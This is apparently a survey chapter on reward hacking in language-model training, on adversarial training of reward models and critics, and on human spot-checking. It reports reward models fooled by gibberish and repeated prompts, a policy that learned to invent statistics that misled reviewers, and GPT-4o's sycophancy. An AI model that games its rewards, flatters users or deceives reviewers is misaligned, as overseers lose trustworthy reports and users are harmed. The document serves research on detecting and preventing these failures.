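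The researchers then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four annotators compared 50 pairs of answers per method without knowing which method had produced them. An attack counted as successful if the reward model rated the attacker's answer higher but the judge preferred the other one. For comparison, they also trained a policy against each reward model for three times the usual number of steps.

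| Critic | What fooled it | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B | Overtrained policy, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish inside a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Missing punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Llama 405B confirmed far fewer of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, a model from the same family, than people did. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial outputs may also fool LLM judges.

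To retrain a critic, the team paired each attack with an ordinary answer that had scored above average, and labelled the ordinary answer as preferred. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human comparisons and trained a new critic from scratch. A few pairs can have a large effect. If the new critic still scored an attack 3 points above the ordinary answer, the loss on that pair would be $-\ln \sigma(-3) \approx 3.05$, roughly ten times the loss on a pair it ranks correctly by one point. Adding many more pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

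After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the new critic kept improving on their starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. In the simulated setting, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is more time for a developer to stop training before quality falls. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. LLM judges and a reward model, not people, assessed the policies trained on real preferences. Some independent support comes from *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), where policies trained with adversarially trained critics drifted less from the original model and an LLM judge tended to prefer them.

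### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The attacks on Llama-Nemotron were still mostly readable text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues showed in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) that reward models can also give high scores to meaningless text. They tested two 8-billion-parameter critics, one of which ranked first on RewardBench 2. In each test, they compared the scores of 800 meaningless outputs with the scores of GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. The two figures in each cell of the middle column come from two versions of the attack.

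| Critic | Gibberish that outscored GPT-5 | Random text that outscored GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, based on Llama | 97.6% and 100% | 0% |
| Skywork-V2, based on Qwen | 97.9% and 92.9% | 1% |

These critics reward particular meaningless patterns that optimisation can find. They don't reward nonsense in general, since random text scored far below GPT-5's answers. Kwa and colleagues had searched for high-scoring strings in earlier reward models and found none worth exploiting. The new result shows that a failed search is weak evidence that a critic has no exploitable strings.

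Exploits that use fluent text often stem partly from human preferences. A critic that overrates long or flattering answers may have learned to do so from labellers who liked them, and a careful reader might make the same mistake. No labeller prefers gibberish to a good answer, so if a critic scores gibberish higher, labelling ordinary answers more carefully would not fix the error. The critic needs training examples of gibberish, which its original data leaves out.

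An ordinary policy may never find these patterns, particularly under a KL penalty, because the model it started from would almost never write them. Zhang and colleagues searched for them deliberately. They suggest adding such text to adversarial training but leave that to future work.

### HARVE: editing the scoring direction

Retraining a critic for every new exploit is slow. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, change only its final step. A reward model represents a prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, $h$, and multiplies it by a scoring vector, $w$, to get the score $r = w \cdot h$. For each type of hack, the researchers collected pairs in which the critic had scored a hacked answer above a good one. They averaged the difference between the two lists and rescaled the result to length 1, which gave a "hacking direction" $v$. The edited scoring vector is

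$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\,(w \cdot v)\,v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_{\text{new}} \cdot v = (1-\alpha)\,(w \cdot v).$$

Suppose the hacked answers in these pairs score 4 points higher on average. With $\alpha$ at 1 the gap disappears, and with $\alpha$ at 1.25 the hacked answers score 1 point lower. The team chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, so the edited critics penalised the hacking direction instead of ignoring it. A similar formula handles several directions at once.

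The study used 1,203 pairs covering 13 types of hack. Of these, 784 were on law, policy and compliance. For those, two attorneys prepared good answers, GPT-5-mini made a flawed copy of each by inserting one fault without changing the length much, and three law students reviewed the pairs. When the fault was the removal of necessary caveats, one of the eight critics preferred the good answer only 21% of the time.

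The edit raised accuracy on the targeted types by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points more than the better of two attempts to fine-tune the critics on the same kind of pairs. Accuracy on the other types changed by between −1.9 and +4.4 points, depending on the critic. But the researchers did not train a policy against an edited critic, and a policy might find a direction to exploit that the edit didn't change. The method also requires access to the critic's weights and doesn't apply to LLM judges that write out their verdicts. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) also uses a reward model's internal representations, but it monitors them for exploitation while the policy trains.

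### Critics that train alongside the policy

Adv-RM and HARVE finish training the critic before policy training starts, but a critic can also keep learning as the policy changes. In an early example from OpenAI, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a "prover" to solve school mathematics problems and a smaller "verifier" to judge the solutions. The prover had two roles. As a helpful prover, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as a sneaky prover, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. Each round began by training a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, which were labelled using the answer key.

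The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. When the verifier had used a hundredth of the prover's training compute, separately trained attackers found no exploit within 8,000 steps after the initial round. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover of equal size can more easily predict its mistakes.

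*RLAC* (2025) applies the idea to free-form text. A biography is fully correct only if all its facts are, so in principle one false fact is enough to reject it. The critic names the fact most likely to be wrong, and an external validator checks it against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it is right, the rewards are reversed. Both models are then trained on these rewards.

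An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way got 88.9% of its facts right in eight-sentence biographies, up from 65.3%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Training with a fixed reward model reached 72.3%. In a similar experiment on code, the critic proposed test cases. The share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, because the policy learned to avoid that critic's usual tests. The share for a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%.

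Most open-ended tasks have no validator. Two methods from 2026 instead train the critic to distinguish reference texts from the policy's texts, and reward the policy when the critic mistakes its text for a reference text. The texts don't need human labeling, because the developer knows where each one came from.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write grant abstracts from titles. Evaluators who had a biomedical PhD or were pursuing one saw a real abstract next to a generated one and had to identify the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time for the trained model, 44% for the same model before training, and 21% to 37% for three frontier models. Each rate has a margin of error of roughly nine points, so the gain from training could be chance, but the lead over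 the frontier models is clear.

However, an abstract can look real without being good. The trained model's later abstracts cited preliminary findings, although it had received only a title. The reward favours invented results, as it does with critics trained on published abstracts.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) combined such a critic with an LLM judge that compared the policy's stories with human ones. A story earned reward only if it won the comparison, and the reward was the critic's estimate of how likely it was that a person had written it. As judged by GPT-5.5, the share of stories that beat their human counterparts rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher share, but more than half of that policy's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. If the policy overuses a tone, the critic can learn to recognise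 its stories by that tone and reward them less, which pushes the policy to vary its stories.

### Why the two sides can cycle

The same pressure can send a policy back and forth between faults. Let $x$ measure how much more ornate the policy's stories are than the human ones, and let $y$ be the extra score the critic gives for ornate prose. In each round, the policy moves towards whatever the critic favours, and the critic marks down whatever the policy overuses:

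$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta y, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = y - \eta x.$$

Training should ideally end at $x = y = 0$, where the stories match the human ones and the critic favours neither style. But squaring and adding the two equations gives

$$x_{\text{new}}^2 + y_{\text{new}}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2),$$

so each round moves the pair further from that point. With a step size $\eta$ of 1, the values develop as follows.

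| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornateness, $x$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Bonus for ornate prose, $y$ | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The stories go from too ornate to too plain and back again, even though each side responds sensibly to the other. Smaller training steps slow this spiral but don't stop it. Real models are more complicated, but *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) lists cycling as one of three familiar failures of adversarial training, along with divergence and mode collapse, where the model produces only a few kinds of output.

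Damani and colleagues saw large swings when their critic read full stories. The critic relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories oscillated. Training became more stable when the critic read summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

Cycles can also occur when the critic forgets. Once the policy drops a trick, its new outputs no longer contain it, so a critic trained only on those outputs may stop penalising it. The trick can then return, much as copying could return in DR Tulu after the system deleted the criterion against it. Bou and colleagues therefore mixed old outputs into the critic's training data. They also calculated rewards with a slowly updated average of the critic's weights, and paused the critic's training when it became too accurate. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) explains that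 a critic that improves too quickly stops giving the policy useful feedback.

In the grant experiment, the critic's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on old abstracts stayed high. This suggests the policy was finding new ways to fool the critic rather than reusing old ones. The policy's results against outside judges still fluctuated but rose overall. The training reward can't show this progress because the critic changes during the run, as DR Tulu's rubrics do.

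### How does anyone know the outputs are bad?

The main objection to adversarial training is that someone has to know that the attacker's outputs are bad. If developers had a reliable way to tell, they could have used it as the reward. Each method's source of labels has gaps.

| Method | Source of the labels | What the labels can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | A second reward model's low score | Bad outputs that both critics overrate |
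| HARVE | Pairs prepared and reviewed by people | Hacks that nobody thought to include |
| Prover-verifier games | An answer key | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| RLAC | Wikipedia or test results | Faults that the validator can't check |
| Critics that learn from references | Where the text came from | Bad texts among the references |

In one test, *RLAC* replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. The policy's factual accuracy fell from 61.9% before training to 60.7% after, which shows that the adversarial loop doesn't help without informative labels. Random verdicts are an extreme case, though, and in the code experiments an imperfect validator still led to small gains.

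For tasks without a validator, researchers have used another model to judge the critic's output. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes a version of RLAC in which a frozen language model decides whether the critic's complaint is justified. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to give written advice, and an LLM judge rewarded the advice if the policy followed it and improved as a result. Alternating critic training with policy training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score from 72.3 to 76.7. In both cases, the models being trained can still learn to exploit the judging model's errors.

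The best reply to the objection is that extreme failures are easy to recognise. A developer who can't say which of two good stories is better can still reject a page of gibberish, and an attacker searches for failures of that kind. Adv-RM supports this. Its automatic labels needed no new human work, people agreed with most of the labels they checked, and about 1,000 of them made policy training more stable.

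Training a critic on adversarial examples becomes harder as the critic improves, because the obvious failures disappear first. In the prover-verifier games, early solutions from the sneaky prover, a model trained to write incorrect solutions that fool the verifier, often contained several blatant mistakes. Later ones could be sound except for one step, such as a wrong translation of the problem into an equation. People with limited time became worse at spotting the incorrect solutions with each round, although Kirchner and colleagues caution that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. An answer key can still settle such cases in school mathematics, but there is none for open-ended tasks such as writing a short story.

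An extreme output can also be good. Missing punctuation was a fault in the answers that Nemotron 340B wrongly scored highly, but the last chapter of James Joyce's *Ulysses* has almost no punctuation. Adv-RM treats strong disagreement between critics as a sign of poor quality. This is reasonable for a chatbot's everyday answers, but in fiction or research it could penalise original work, as the cautious rules for combining critics can.

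Other failures never look extreme. A research plan can read well and prove impractical only after months of work, and tidy code can become hard to maintain a year later. An attacker like the one in Adv-RM is also not rewarded for finding faults that both its critics miss, so the retrained critic keeps any bias the two critics share, such as a preference for long answers.

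## Human spot-checks and how people are misled

People can notice faults that every critic misses, but a policy writes far too many outputs for people to read them all. Developers therefore rely on spot-checks, in which people assess a small sample. They use the results to decide when to stop training, to correct the critic with fresh labels, or to approve a model for release. A sample that suits one use can be poor for another. Deciding when to stop requires comparing outputs from different points in training, correcting the critic requires examples that it scores wrongly, and approving a release requires good evidence that serious faults are rare.

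### How many outputs to check

Suppose 2% of a policy's outputs contain an exploit. The chance that 150 random checks include at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%.$$

If reviewers recognise only half of the exploits they see, each check has a 1% chance of catching one, and the chance of catching at least one in 150 checks falls to $1 - 0.99^{150}$, or 78%. Getting back to 95% takes about 300 checks. The table gives the chance of catching at least one exploit in 150 checks.

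| Share of outputs with the exploit | Reviewers recognise all | Reviewers recognise half | Reviewers recognise a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 78% |
| 2% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 7% | 1% |

Spot-checks usually catch common exploits that people can recognise, but often miss rare or subtle ones. If 150 checks turn up nothing, the developer can only be 95% confident that the exploit appears in fewer than about 2% of outputs, or 4% if reviewers miss half of the cases.

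Deciding when to stop training takes more checks than measuring quality at one checkpoint, because the developer is looking for a change in quality. If people check 150 outputs from each of two checkpoints and approve about half, the measured difference in approval rates has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a real decline of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

### Which outputs to check

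A successful exploit raises the critic's score, so exploits tend to be among the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs contain an exploit, and 160 of those are in the top-scoring tenth. Then 16% of the outputs in that tenth contain one, and checking 18 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit, if the checker recognizes it. High-scoring outputs also matter most for correcting the critic, because training reinforces them. But a developer who labels only high-scoring outputs won't find the good work that the critic underrates.

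When several critics score the same outputs, people can check the ones on which the critics disagree most. At least one critic must be wrong about each of these, so each human label is likely to correct a critic's error. But this method misses the errors that all the critics share.

Targeted samples also overstate how common a problem is. In the example, a developer who looked only at the top tenth would find exploits in 16% of those outputs, when the true share across all outputs is 2%. Targeted checks are therefore best for finding exploits and retraining the critic, and random checks for deciding when to stop or whether to release.

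### Correcting an average score with a small human sample

A developer may have a critic's scores for thousands of outputs and human labels for only a few hundred. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine them. Take the critic's average score over all $N$ outputs, then subtract its average error on the $n$ outputs that people also scored:

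$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j),$$

where $f$ is the critic's score and $y$ is the human one. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(f-y)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}}.$$

Suppose an LLM judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People check 200 other answers, chosen at random. They reject 26 that the judge passed and accept 4 that it failed. The judge's pass rate on these answers is too high by 22/200, or 11 points, so the corrected pass rate is 69%, with a margin of error of about 5.2 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of about 6.4 points, so the judge's scores add about as much information as 100 more human labels.

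The correction doesn't require an accurate judge, but a very inaccurate one can make the result less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge's scores less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

How much human work this saves depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's scores and human scores. With the best weighting and unlimited judge scores, $n$ human labels give as precise an estimate as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels would without the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for right-or-wrong scores, this number is at most $2n$ when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In their experiments, savings above a factor of two appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A developer who trains a frontier model has no stronger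 judge, so a correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

The human labels must also come from the policy that the developer is evaluating. Suppose that before training, a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Training leaves the share of good answers at 50% but makes the bad ones more persuasive, so the judge now passes 50% of them. Its overall pass rate rises from 55% to 70%. If the developer corrects the new figure using the old error rates, the estimated share of good answers is

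$$\frac{0.70 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} \approx 71\%.$$

The correction has turned a false gain of 15 points into one of 21.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a failure in real data. On biology questions, one judge's pass rate was 38 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when it graded a Qwen model, but only 9 points higher when it graded a Gemma model. Using the same error rates for both models could lead evaluators to conclude with confidence that the worse model was better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that reusing error rates across models is safe if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Training against a judge tends to break that condition, because the policy learns what makes the judge pass a wrong answer.

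A corrected average can help a developer decide when to stop training or whether to release the model. But it doesn't change the scores of individual outputs, so a policy trained on those scores can keep exploiting the same errors. To prevent that, the developer has to retrain the critic.

### Repeated rounds of human labelling

The classic example of retraining is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). The team found that their reward models were less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a lack of high-scoring training examples. They therefore had crowdworkers compare answers from their best current policy, added the comparisons to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and policy. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 new comparisons. Policies'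 answers tend to become less varied during training, so the team also collected answers from several versions at once.

To test whether fresh data helped, they trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used only comparisons of answers from the original model. The second used equal parts of those, comparisons of answers that an earlier reward model had selected, and comparisons from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The result supports collecting labels on better answers, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the weekly rounds and how much from the selected answers.

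The comparisons also became harder to predict as the answers improved. The final reward model picked the preferred answer in 74% of pairs from the original model but only 67% of pairs from the weekly rounds. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' labels only about 63% of the time. Crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, and more rounds of labelling would not correct that preference.

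*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) kept the repeated rounds but replaced the people with a preference model trained on public datasets, because open-source projects can rarely afford continuous human feedback. Their method provides new comparisons of the current policy's answers, but the preference model that labels them keeps making the same errors. The survey by Wang and colleagues warns that policies and critics that adapt to each other over repeated rounds often end up with the same blind spots. Human labels can correct these only if people notice the errors the critic misses.

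### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether human reviewers still recognise a model's mistakes after it has been trained on a stand-in for human approval. They used two tasks with known answers, so they could tell when the reviewers were wrong.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of such arguments and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right.

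In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs. In a pilot study, reviewers had tested each program with 2.4 simple inputs on average, so the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
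|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, reviewers were wrong more often than if they had guessed between the two answers. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

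The trained question-answering model invented statistics and quotations that readers found convincing, and it argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so reviewers had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the model's mistakes misled people far less often.

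These figures show how training can make a spot-check less likely to catch a fault, even if the number of checks stays the same. Suppose again that 2% of outputs contain a fault. If reviewers recognised it 59% of the time, the rate for wrong answers before training with the task-specific reward model, 150 checks would have an 83% chance of catching it. At the rate after training, 35%, the chance would be 65%. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples may be misled in the same way.

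### A challenge to the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code and argues that bugs may explain much of the effect. In the question-answering task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right. The policy saw only a short opening section during training. Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86–88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a policy can only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

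They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the policy no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward hacking did not return. Cut-off text also affected about a third of the programming prompts, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code.

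In a reply printed with an earlier version of the critique, Wen's team argued that such cuts are common in popular training software. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so their results don't overturn the finding that reviewers with the passage in front of them approved far more wrong answers after training. The critique does undermine the claim that ordinary training produces this effect, and the size of the effect is probably inflated. Developers can avoid the effect where they can give the policy and the critic the information needed to find and recognise a right answer, but in many open-ended tasks they can't. For example, a critic that reads a research proposal can't confirm the preliminary results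 it mentions, so a policy may again learn to produce convincing answers more easily than correct ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, made it sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

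The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

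Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of users and compare the results. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, since some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

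The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test had far more participants than the expert review, but its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If users rate flattery highly, it raises both the reward and the test result, however many users take part. The expert testers judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, so their review was a more independent reference evaluation. The only evidence is OpenAI's own accounts, which give no figures for the tests and describe their explanation of the causes as an early assessment.

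OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would give spot-checks more weight, add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and announce even small updates. In its earlier account, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to give users more control over the model's personality.

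### Help for the checkers

If people miss faults, a critic that points them out could help. OpenAI built one for code called CriticGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found a real problem. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning.

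CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints. People who worked with it wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone.

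The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The comparison exaggerates how much the critiques improved people's judgment, because the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged. It is still good evidence that a critic can direct people to the answers worth checking. Checking the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first also turned up more real problems and fewer imaginary ones.

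When faults are rare, reviewers spend much of their time on false alarms. Suppose 3 of 150 outputs contain an exploit, and a critic flags 80% of exploits and 10% of good outputs. It will flag two or three exploits and about 15 good outputs, so reviewers have to reject most of its warnings without dismissing the real ones. A critic that is stricter about what it flags, such as Meta's Code Quality Score, raises fewer false alarms but misses more faults. McAleese and colleagues could trade one kind of error for the other by changing how many comments CriticGPT made, but they didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

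"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs", the paper that introduced CriticGPT, didn't train a policy on labels from reviewers who used the critic, and it warns that a critic may introduce consistent biases into those labels. A policy could exploit these biases just as it can exploit biases in a reward model. CriticGPT itself learned from a reward model trained to predict contractors' opinions, so it may have learned to make criticisms that sound persuasive as well as ones that are correct.

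*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys newer evaluators that use explicit checks to reach their judgments, rather than only commenting on what they read. Such checks could also help human reviewers, who can run a failing test or open a cited source instead of deciding whether to trust the evaluator's comment. This approach is less useful for work that can't be checked this way, such as the ending of a story.

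### What checking costs

The time per judgment varies widely between tasks. The table shows how many hours 150 judgments would take at the rates in these studies, if made once and if repeated at each of ten checkpoints.

| Judgment | Time for each | 150 judgments | Ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about a passage, in Wen's study | 3 minutes | 7.5 hours | 75 hours |
| Short program, in Wen's study | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 25 hours | Up to 250 hours |
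| Written review of code, in McAleese's study | About 50 minutes | 125 hours | 1,250 hours |

Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct judgment about a passage and $1.50 for each wrong one, so 150 judgments would cost between $225 and $450. Experts cost more and are harder to find. Goel and colleagues, whose experts spent 225 hours on research plans, used them only for the final evaluation because of the cost and delay. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, notes that a developer who wants to add a newer model to an expert study may no longer have access to the same experts, and that different experts would give different scores.

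With a fixed budget, a developer has to choose between many quick checks and a few thorough ones. In 7.5 hours, reviewers can make 150 three-minute checks or nine fifty-minute ones. If 2% of outputs contain an exploit, nine perfect checks have only a 17% chance of finding one. The quick checks are more likely to find one as long as reviewers recognise more than about 6% of the exploits they see. But if half of the outputs share a fault that nobody can recognise in three minutes, such as proposing a research plan that would fail in practice, the quick checks will all miss it, while nine thorough ones will almost certainly find it.
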